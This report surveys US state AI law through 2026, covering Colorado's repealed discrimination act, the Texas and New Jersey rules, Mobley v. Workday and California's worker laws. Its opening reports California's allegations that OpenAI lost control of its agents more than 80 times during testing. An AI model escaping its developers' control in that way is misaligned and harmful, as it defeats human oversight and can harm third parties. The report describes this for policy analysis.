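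In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate containment or monitoring, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta still has to prove these allegations. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also reported that Bonta accused OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with little beyond public information and heavily redacted messages.

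If the figure of 80 is right, investigators used their general powers to obtain information that SB 53 had not made public. California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

### Illinois and California's next step

KPMG reports that Illinois enacted its own frontier law, SB 315, in mid-2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but restores an audit requirement that both had dropped. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and must publish a summary of the findings. If California had such a rule, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have examined the Midas Project's accusation. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have also introduced frontier bills. The Michigan bill, introduced by Republican Sarah Lightner, includes outside audits.

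Newsom signed two more California bills in 2026 that prepare for outside checks on AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond the 2023 order. The state would set minimum safety standards itself, and developers would undergo independent testing during training and development as well as at release. Officials could order an emergency shutdown of a model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom blamed the federal government's "reckless failure" to oversee AI. Alondra Nelson, who had condemned the revocation on the day it happened, was among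 the experts who advised on the recommendations.

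## The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in Colorado, Virginia and Texas

Civil-rights groups wanted companies to test automated systems for discrimination and fix any they found before using the systems on people. Colorado was the first state to enact a broad duty of this kind. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024, eight months before the revocation, when the Biden administration was still pursuing the same goal. Colorado never enforced the act, and in May 2026 legislators replaced it with a law that contains no such duty. In the meantime, Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill, and Texas had passed a law that punishes only intentional discrimination.

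### What the 2024 Colorado law required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. It defined algorithmic discrimination as any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that resulted from using an AI system and disadvantaged people because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability.

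The word "impact" extended the definition to unintended effects, but the word "unlawful", which critics of the act often overlooked, limited it. On a natural reading, a hiring program that rejected more women than men would not have breached the act if the employer could defend it under existing law as job-related and necessary.

The act's central duty required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, requires a company to take sensible precautions but not to prevent every bad result. Developers owed this duty only for the uses they intended and had contracted for. Companies that followed the act's specific requirements were presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

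Those requirements were extensive:

- Developers had to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system for discrimination, how they had checked the training data for bias and what they had done to reduce the risk.
- Deployers had to run a risk-management program and write an impact assessment at least once a year. Those with fewer than 50 employees were exempt if they did not train the system on their own data.
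- Deployers had to notify people before using a system on them. After an adverse decision they had to give the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.
- Developers and deployers had to tell the attorney general within 90 days if they discovered that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The act's duties resembled the minimum practices that the White House had set for federal agencies two months earlier in M-24-10, but also applied to private companies.

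### Virginia's veto

Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2094 in February 2025. Like Colorado's law, the bill imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers and required impact assessments, but it covered fewer systems because the AI's output had to be the principal basis for a decision.

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. He argued that it would discourage investment, that startups without large legal departments would find it especially hard to follow, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination. His last argument is only partly right, because existing law generally doesn't require an employer to check a program's results before anyone complains.

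### The Texas intent standard

In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, introduced a bill similar to Colorado's law, with a duty of care and impact assessments. In March 2025 he replaced it with the much narrower House Bill 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June. The resulting law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026.

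The Texas act forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class, and it states that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Suppose a Texas employer uses a screening program that passes women at 75 percent of the rate for men. That gap alone would not prove a violation, even if the program measured nothing relevant to the job. The Texas attorney general would need further evidence of intent, such as a message in which a manager recommended the program because it filtered out women.

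Texas can fine a company up to $200,000 for a violation it cannot correct, ten times Colorado's maximum. But the Texas act covers only intentional discrimination, so it leaves out the most common cause of biased software, which is past hiring data that nobody examined.

Supporters of an intent standard can reasonably argue that a small company cannot easily predict how a purchased program will treat every group, and that a rule against deliberate discrimination is simple to understand. The act also gives companies some reason to look for problems, since a company that finds a violation through its own testing can use this as a defense. Rejected applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and the state's older employment statute.

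### The federal order against disparate impact

Trump had adopted a similar position for federal enforcement two months before Abbott signed the Texas act. His order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation that includes such liability. The attorney general and the chair of the EEOC had 45 days to review pending investigations and lawsuits that relied on it, and other agencies had to review their own cases on housing and credit. Agencies had 90 days to review existing court orders and settlements.

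The order's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to hire by race. An employer who fears a lawsuit over statistics may decide it is safest to balance its hires by race, whatever the applicants' merits.

The disparate-impact doctrine originated in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers, and white employees who had never met them were doing the jobs well. The Supreme Court held that the company could not keep requirements unrelated to the work, whether or not it intended to discriminate. An employer in that position can comply by dropping such requirements, without considering anyone's race when hiring.

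Trump could not repeal Title VII, but he had more control over regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. A year after the order told the attorney general to look for ways to challenge state disparate-impact laws, the department argued against Colorado's law on constitutional grounds.

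### How Colorado's law ended

Polis had doubts about SB 24-205 when he signed it. He wrote that anti-discrimination laws "generally focus on prohibiting intentional discriminatory conduct", whereas this law regulated results regardless of intent. He overstated the contrast, since Title VII had covered unintended effects for decades. A month later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise the law.

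Colorado legislators could not agree on how to amend the state's AI law in their 2025 session. That May, Governor Jared Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress asked them to postpone the law until January 2027. In August, Weiser called it "really problematic". Polis called a special session that month, and legislators delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 without changing its requirements. In December, President Trump named Colorado's law in an order against state AI regulation.

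On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser to block the law. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes Polis's and Weiser's doubts about the law at length as evidence against it. On 24 April the Justice Department filed its own complaint, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the court allowed the department to join the case.

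On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement at the request of all three parties. The order barred Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurred before the court ruled on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, or in the two weeks after that ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Weiser had agreed to the pause, so it is not evidence that the judge thought the law unconstitutional.

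Legislators took up a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Polis signed it two days later. Rodriguez, who wrote the 2024 act, was a lead sponsor of the bill that repealed it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described support for the new bill as broad and bipartisan.

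### What the replacement dropped and kept

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology" and does not use the term "high-risk". It covers much the same fields as the earlier law, except legal services.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk-management program | Required | Dropped |
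| Impact assessment | At least once a year | Dropped |
| Telling the attorney general about discovered discrimination | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Included tests for bias | Kept for uses, training data, limitations and known risks |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, and how the AI contributed | Description of the decision and the technology's role, within 30 days |
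| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Private lawsuits under the act | None | None |
| Starting date | 30 June 2026, after one delay | 1 January 2027 |

In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, a note for clients of the law firm Skadden, Levi and Ghaemmaghami attribute the new wording partly to a wish to avoid the label of an AI law. The new act mentions discrimination only to preserve and adjust liability under other laws, although they write that it never mentions discrimination.

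The new act is broad in one respect, because it applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. M-25-21, the White House's 2025 rules for federal agencies, applies only if the output is a principal basis for the decision. A federal agency can therefore exclude a ranking program from those rules more easily than a Colorado company can exclude one from the act.

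The statute also defines human review strictly. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. But a company can refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define.

The exemptions narrow the act considerably. Most of it does not apply to health-care organizations covered by federal privacy law, except in their role as employers. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on insurance algorithms automatically comply. Lenders can rely on the notices that federal credit law already requires if those notices also include the information Colorado requires. Companies may withhold trade secrets if they tell the person affected.

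The new act also states that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and that courts should divide fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended or agreed. A contract can no longer make one company pay for the other's discrimination, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) said companies should review their contracts with AI vendors immediately as a result. A supermarket that buys a biased résumé scorer may therefore find it easier to hold the seller responsible.

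### One rejected applicant under the two laws

Imagine that a Denver company with 400 employees uses the screening program from the Texas example. It rejects a woman on 1 March 2027.

Under the 2024 act, the company would already have had to write an impact assessment that considered the risk of discrimination. A careful assessment would probably have compared men's and women's pass rates and found the gap. The company would then have had to take reasonable steps, such as removing an irrelevant factor that counted against women. If it found that the program had unlawfully discriminated, it would have had to tell the attorney general. It would also have had to tell the applicant that it was using the program, give her the main reasons for her rejection, and let her correct her data and appeal. She could not have sued under the act, but the attorney general could have acted without a complaint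 from her.

Under the 2026 act, a notice beside the online application form can be enough to tell the applicant about the program. By 31 March the company must explain in plain language what part the program played in her rejection. If she asks, it must tell her the program's name, version and developer and the kinds of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied this information. If she learned that the program had recorded four years of experience instead of nine, she could correct the error and ask a person to reconsider. She could not demand a change to the score, because the right to correction does not cover scores or predictions.

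The new act does not require anyone to calculate the two pass rates. The applicant would learn that software had scored her, but not that it passed 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women. She could still bring a claim under Title VII or the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and under the state law she could name the developer as well as the employer. The company must keep relevant records for three years, which might help her, but she would first have to suspect that her sex had affected the outcome.

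The new act could work better for correcting a mistake in one person's file, because a dated explanation and a review by someone with real authority may be more useful than an annual assessment of the whole system.

### The free-speech argument

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* groups xAI's claims into four theories: free speech, interference with commerce between states, vagueness and equal protection. The free-speech claim is the most developed. xAI cites Supreme Court decisions that protect video games and social media companies' selection of posts, and argues that training a language model is also expression. It says that it designed its model, Grok, to seek the truth, and that preventing disparate impact would force it to change Grok's training data, fine-tuning or instructions. In xAI's view, this would in effect make it express Colorado's views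 on fairness.

The best answer to the free-speech objection is that Colorado was regulating decisions about people. Anti-discrimination law often limits words that form part of such a decision. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court noted that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without being a regulation of speech. A score that removes someone from a shortlist is more like that sign than like an essay, because it is part of a decision about that person.

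This answer works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. xAI said the act was broad enough to cover Grok when an employer used it to write interview questions or put applicants' names and grades in a spreadsheet. xAI was right that the drafting was loose, though the developer's duty covered only uses it intended and had contracted for. SB 26-189 deals with much of the problem by excluding tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to review.

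xAI also objected to having to publish how it managed the risk of discrimination. The company had already lost the first round of a related case in California, where a law makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported in March that the judge refused a preliminary injunction, in part because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The company has appealed. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that the case could still weaken transparency laws across the country. The California decision does not bind a court in Colorado, and a summary of training data is less contentious than a statement about discrimination. Still, the appeal matters to Colorado because disclosure is most of what remains there.

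xAI's interstate commerce claim looks weaker. The company is based in California and has no office in Colorado, so it argued that the act would govern work done entirely elsewhere. But the Supreme Court ruled in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects how companies operate in other states.

### The equal-protection argument

The Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits government discrimination by race and sex, and left the free-speech argument to xAI. The department objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity (Justice Department, 2026). Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

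The first objection applies the reasoning of the April 2025 order to software. A developer that must avoid unequal results has to measure results by race and sex, and may then adjust the program until the results look acceptable. Whether this is discriminatory depends on the adjustment. Adding five points to every woman's score would treat applicants differently because of sex, and Title VII has banned such adjustments since 1991. Removing a penalty for gaps in employment, if such gaps do not predict performance, applies the same rule to everyone. Colorado's duty of reasonable care could have led developers to make either kind of change.

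The Supreme Court has never held disparate-impact liability unconstitutional. In 2015 it allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that racial quotas would raise serious constitutional questions. The court has since become more hostile to the use of race, as in its 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions, so the department's argument had a realistic chance on appeal.

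The department's second objection was stronger. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department described this as an exemption for discriminatory algorithms. The text was narrower than that, because it covered widening the pool but not selecting from it. A company might have used it to advertise engineering jobs to more women. But the exemption favored some kinds of group-based outreach over others, and the act did not define "historical discrimination". A court could have struck down the exemption and left the rest of the act in force.

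No court appears to have decided any of these claims against Colorado by early December 2026. Mills (2026) reported on 8 October, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that the case was continuing. SB 26-189 removed both the duty and the diversity exemption, which may have made much of the dispute moot.

### What caused the retreat

Levi and Ghaemmaghami think Colorado probably replaced the law in response to the lawsuit, the federal intervention and Trump's December order. The timing suggests that federal pressure played a smaller role. Polis wanted changes in May 2024, when Biden was president, and in May 2025 he asked for almost the same starting date that the replacement now has. A new proposal was also under discussion before xAI sued. Rocky Mountain Voice, a regional news outlet, quotes Rodriguez as saying in March 2026 that the proposal's drafters had "kept the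 framework".

Business opposition had the longest and most consistent influence. Companies called the act unworkable and especially costly for small firms, and the May 2025 letter from Polis and the others repeated the worry that it would drive businesses out of the state. This influence is hard to separate from the governor's own views. Polis also supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, which Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed, so Trump did not need to persuade him. Youngkin's veto and the narrowing of the Texas bill fit the same explanation, since both came more than a year before the Justice Department went to court over a state AI law.

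Federal pressure probably sped up the final change. According to xAI, nobody had introduced a bill to amend the act by 9 April, yet five weeks later it had been replaced. But the legislature also had its own reason to hurry, because its session was ending in mid-May and the act was due to take effect on 30 June. It is harder to tell whether the suit changed the replacement's content. The replacement dropped every duty to prevent discrimination, which was the main target of both complaints, and this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

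The revocation had little direct effect on Colorado, because SB 24-205 never depended on Biden's order. However, the federal government went from writing similar rules for itself in 2024 to suing to stop Colorado's by 2026.

Federal pressure continued after the act's repeal. In July, Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal still singled out the repealed law. The Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy under which companies could be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

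### Refinement or retreat

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) condemned the removal of "many important safety and testing requirements". The privacy group objected that many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions were exempt and that individuals could not sue over violations. The 2024 act did not allow individuals to sue either.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) defended the new law, arguing that it moved attention from the technology to its real-world results. That is true for individuals who receive a refusal, but not for groups, because the new law drops the 2024 act's requirement that companies look for unequal results. A better defense is that explanations and human review, if people actually receive them, would help more than an impact assessment that no company ever had to write. The state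 had already postponed the 2024 act once and agreed not to enforce it, and might have lost it in court.

In the civil-rights groups' view, the new law still wrongly relies on individuals to challenge automated decisions, which few people do. Colorado's notices should lead more people to request reviews, but reviews of individual decisions will not reveal a pattern that appears only across hundreds of applicants.

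Much now depends on the attorney general's rules, which the statute requires by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. On the chamber's behalf, Crenshaw complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that parts of the draft went beyond the statute and that the department had not estimated the cost to businesses. The department had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this assurance would not bind it later.

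EPIC and two other consumer groups called the draft a positive step. But Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, testified at the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers go on avoiding responsibility for harm.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's suit might delay the new law. Under the April agreement, xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the compliance date.

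Enforcement will begin on a small scale. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the budget year that ends in June 2027, legislators gave the department an extra $46,190 for the new act, assuming the work would require the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee.

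## Automated decisions at work and under existing civil-rights law

While Colorado abandoned its new duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, California, Illinois and New Jersey applied their older anti-discrimination statutes to automated tools. In all three, an employer can be liable for a biased screening program even if nobody intended the bias, and a rejected applicant can sue. Unions also won several California laws on AI at work in September 2026, a year after the governor vetoed their first attempt.

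The three states began this work before the revocation. California's civil-rights regulators held a hearing on algorithms and bias in April 2021, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *CRD Automated Decision Regulations Initial Statement* (2024). New Jersey proposed its rules in June 2024, and Illinois enacted its law that August.

### California's rules on hiring software

California's employment rules took effect on 1 October 2025. They interpret the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main law against job discrimination. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) summarizes the central prohibition: an employer may not use an automated-decision system that discriminates against a person or class of people on a basis the act protects. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations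 to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives the example of a tool that rejects women because it imitates a company's mostly male workforce. Under the rules, a puzzle or game may also be an unlawful medical inquiry if it draws out information about a disability.

Employers must keep their automated-decision data for at least four years. A rejected applicant may have to sue to see every applicant's results, but the employer should still have them.

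California's rules do not require employers to test their software for bias. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) lists testing among the requirements but then explains that the rules treat it as neither necessary nor sufficient. *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* (Ward, 2025) likewise told members of the California Chamber of Commerce that testing was optional. But a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how recently and how well, and how it responded to the results. An employer that never compared the results for men and women has a weaker defense, and one that found a gap and did nothing may be in an even worse position.

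Employers won several changes before the rules became final. An early draft would have made the employer prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, and would have extended liability to companies that merely design, advertise or sell a tool. The final rules generally drop both provisions. They also require a "substantial disparity" in selection rates but, as Waddell and colleagues complain, do not define the term. A vendor can still be liable as the employer's agent if it performs a function that employers traditionally perform, such as screening applicants. The California Supreme Court had already held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that people can sue such agents directly if the agents have at least five employees.

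Someone who suspects discrimination can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, which can investigate or clear the way for a lawsuit.

### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer-privacy law, issued rules that took effect in January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The rules apply mainly to companies with more than about $26 million in annual revenue or with personal data on at least 100,000 people or households.

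The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions about work, pay, housing, lending, education or health care. A company must notify people before using it on them, explain on request how it reached a result, and usually let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse if it uses the tool only to judge whether an applicant can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception has a reason to test its tool, because it needs some evidence of both.

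The rules have a large gap. A company can avoid them by having a person who understands the output review it with other relevant information, if that person has the authority to change the decision. Federal agencies can use a similar argument to keep their systems out of the high-impact category. Only the agency and the state attorney general can enforce the privacy rules, so individuals cannot sue under them.

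### Illinois and New Jersey

Illinois's HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act. It bars employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination in areas such as recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, according to LegiScan's *IL HB3773* (2024). It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. In a segregated city, a program that favors applicants from certain zip codes can exclude most Black applicants even if it has no data on race.

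Employers must say when they use AI for these purposes. Ogletree Deakins reports that the Human Rights Act generally covers anyone who employs one person in Illinois for at least 20 weeks, so the law reaches even very small businesses. SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* explains that people can file a charge with the state or bring a civil case under the existing act. HB 3773 does not specify whether an employer can defend a biased tool as necessary for the business, so courts or the state's human-rights department may have to decide.

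New Jersey went furthest in writing disparate impact into its rules. The rules took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025). That month, the US Justice Department was removing the doctrine from its rules for organizations that receive federal money.

The New Jersey rules apply to housing and lending as well as employment. In employment, the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) covers any software, system or process meant to "automate, aid, or replace" human decisions, including programs that only assist a manager. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) lists résumé scorers, facial-analysis software and online forms that filter applicants by when they can work among the covered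 tools. A form that rejects everyone unavailable on Saturdays would exclude many observant Jews.

In New Jersey, an employer can be liable for a tool it bought from someone else, even if it took reasonable but unsuccessful steps to prevent the harm, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. That is stricter than Colorado's 2024 act, under which reasonable care was enough. A rejected applicant in New Jersey can complain to the state's Division on Civil Rights or sue under its Law Against Discrimination.

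| | What an employer may not do | What it must keep or disclose | Who can enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment rules | Use a system that discriminates | Automated-decision data for four years | The Civil Rights Department and individuals |
| California privacy rules | Use covered technology without the required notice and rights | Notice before use; an explanation on request | The privacy agency and the attorney general |
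| Illinois HB 3773 | Use AI with a discriminatory effect, or zip codes as a proxy | Notice that it uses AI | The state and individuals |
| New Jersey rules | Use a tool with an unjustified disparate impact | No general notice to applicants | The Division on Civil Rights and individuals |

### Why these rules lasted

In 2025, California's civil-rights regulators completed their employment rules, while the state legislature rejected a bill similar to Colorado's, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits*. The regulators already had the power to interpret the Fair Employment and Housing Act, so they did not need votes from legislators whom business groups were lobbying.

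The rules also rely on tests that courts already know. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025) describes the New Jersey rules as largely restating a three-step framework from the state's Supreme Court. That framework closely resembles the Title VII test. If a future governor withdrew the rules, the statute and these precedents would remain. Colorado's duty existed only in its 2024 act, so it ended when legislators repealed the act.

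The state rules that lasted told employers how an existing ban on discrimination applied to software, while Colorado's act would have added new duties to that ban. Narrow scope explains less of the difference. The Illinois law and California's employment rules cover only work, but New Jersey's rules cover most of the fields that Colorado's act did. Existing agency powers cannot be the whole explanation, because Illinois also needed a new statute. Party politics cannot be either, because Democrats controlled Colorado too.

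This durability involved a tradeoff for the civil-rights groups, because none of the three states requires every employer to test a tool before using it on people. Most of the burden still falls on applicants who suspect discrimination and are willing to pursue a claim. The rules are also new, and no court appears to have decided how they apply to a particular AI tool. If the Supreme Court accepted the Justice Department's argument that laws like Colorado's push companies to consider race, New Jersey's rules would be vulnerable as well.

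### Mobley v. Workday

A leading lawsuit over hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large companies use to process job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability under federal laws that long predate such software.

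Workday did not employ Mobley or decide to reject him, so he first had to show that he could sue it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. The EEOC supported that theory in a brief. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the decision could significantly expand AI vendors' liability. The decision also makes it harder for employers to escape liability by blaming the software, and for vendors to escape it by blaming employers.

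In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can choose to join. The group could be very large, since Workday said in court filings that its customers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Lin reasoned that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen people, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. The decision is preliminary, and Workday can ask the court to reconsider it after the two sides exchange evidence.

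By then the federal government had changed position. The EEOC later deleted the guidance it had relied on in its brief, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* points out, and Trump had ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact. The case could continue because private individuals had brought it, which supports the civil-rights groups' preference for laws that let people sue.

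In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had ruled that way, HR Dive reported. Lin rejected the argument in March. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing (2026) thought commentators had exaggerated the ruling's importance, since a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

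In June, Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Those claims could become important if the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California's federal courts, sides with the Seventh and Eleventh on the federal statute. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) shows that on 6 July Lin refused to let Workday appeal that question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. The case appears to have gone no further by early December 2026. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and no court has yet found that it does.

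Only one earlier case over automated hiring was resolved quickly, and its facts were unusually simple. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit alleging that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. A rule like that is visible in the code, whereas Mobley's lawyers must show a pattern in the results of a complex system that many employers use in different ways.

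### Labor's program and the first "No Robo Bosses" bill

Unions also wanted rules on automated discipline and other practices that anti-discrimination law does not cover. They pursued these rules mainly through SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in December 2024.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), covered independent contractors as well as employees. It had four main parts:

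- Employers had to give workers 30 days' written notice before introducing a system that would affect decisions about pay, schedules, discipline or other conditions, and had to tell job applicants if software would help decide whether to hire them.
- They could not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone, or to "deactivate" a contractor, which means cutting off access to work on an app. If they relied on it primarily, a person had to review the output and any other relevant information.
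- They could not use customer ratings as the only or primary data for a system that made employment decisions.
- A worker who had been disciplined or dismissed could obtain the past year's data that the system had mainly used.

The legislature passed SB 7 in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. He shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to harmless tools. He also thought customer ratings could help employers reward good staff. His objection to the notices had some merit, since the bill would have required companies to announce even a program that only suggested shift times. But his complaint that the bill did not directly address misuse was less fair, because its rules on discipline and dismissal did address it directly.

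The AFL-CIO published its "Workers First" agenda the same month. Its principles included stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, better training, copyright protection, and a role for workers in research and development. It also called for civil-rights protections and for the government to set an example through its purchasing. The agenda listed goals for legislators and negotiators but did not bind any employer. The federation's state branches now have a joint task force on AI, co-led by Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 7.

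### The worker laws of 2026

McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in February 2026. It dropped the advance notices, the notice to job applicants and the limit on customer ratings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). It was stricter than SB 7 in one respect, barring employers from using a system's output against a worker if the human reviewer could not corroborate it or found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14, and the Senate gave final approval 28 to 10, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it applies from 1 July 2027.

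Late amendments weakened the human review requirement. The June version of the bill would have required an "independent investigation". CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the final version lets the reviewer corroborate the output using the data that produced it or other relevant information.

The committee's analysis describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans, where the system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who checked only the log of safety violations would confirm the mistake, but watching the video would probably reveal it. The final law could therefore allow a fairly superficial review. Workers can still learn that software was the primary basis for the decision and get a description of the data it used about them.

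Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that Newsom signed three other laws on AI and surveillance at work that day. SB 951 requires employers to disclose in their existing mass-layoff notices when automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses. AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331 generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

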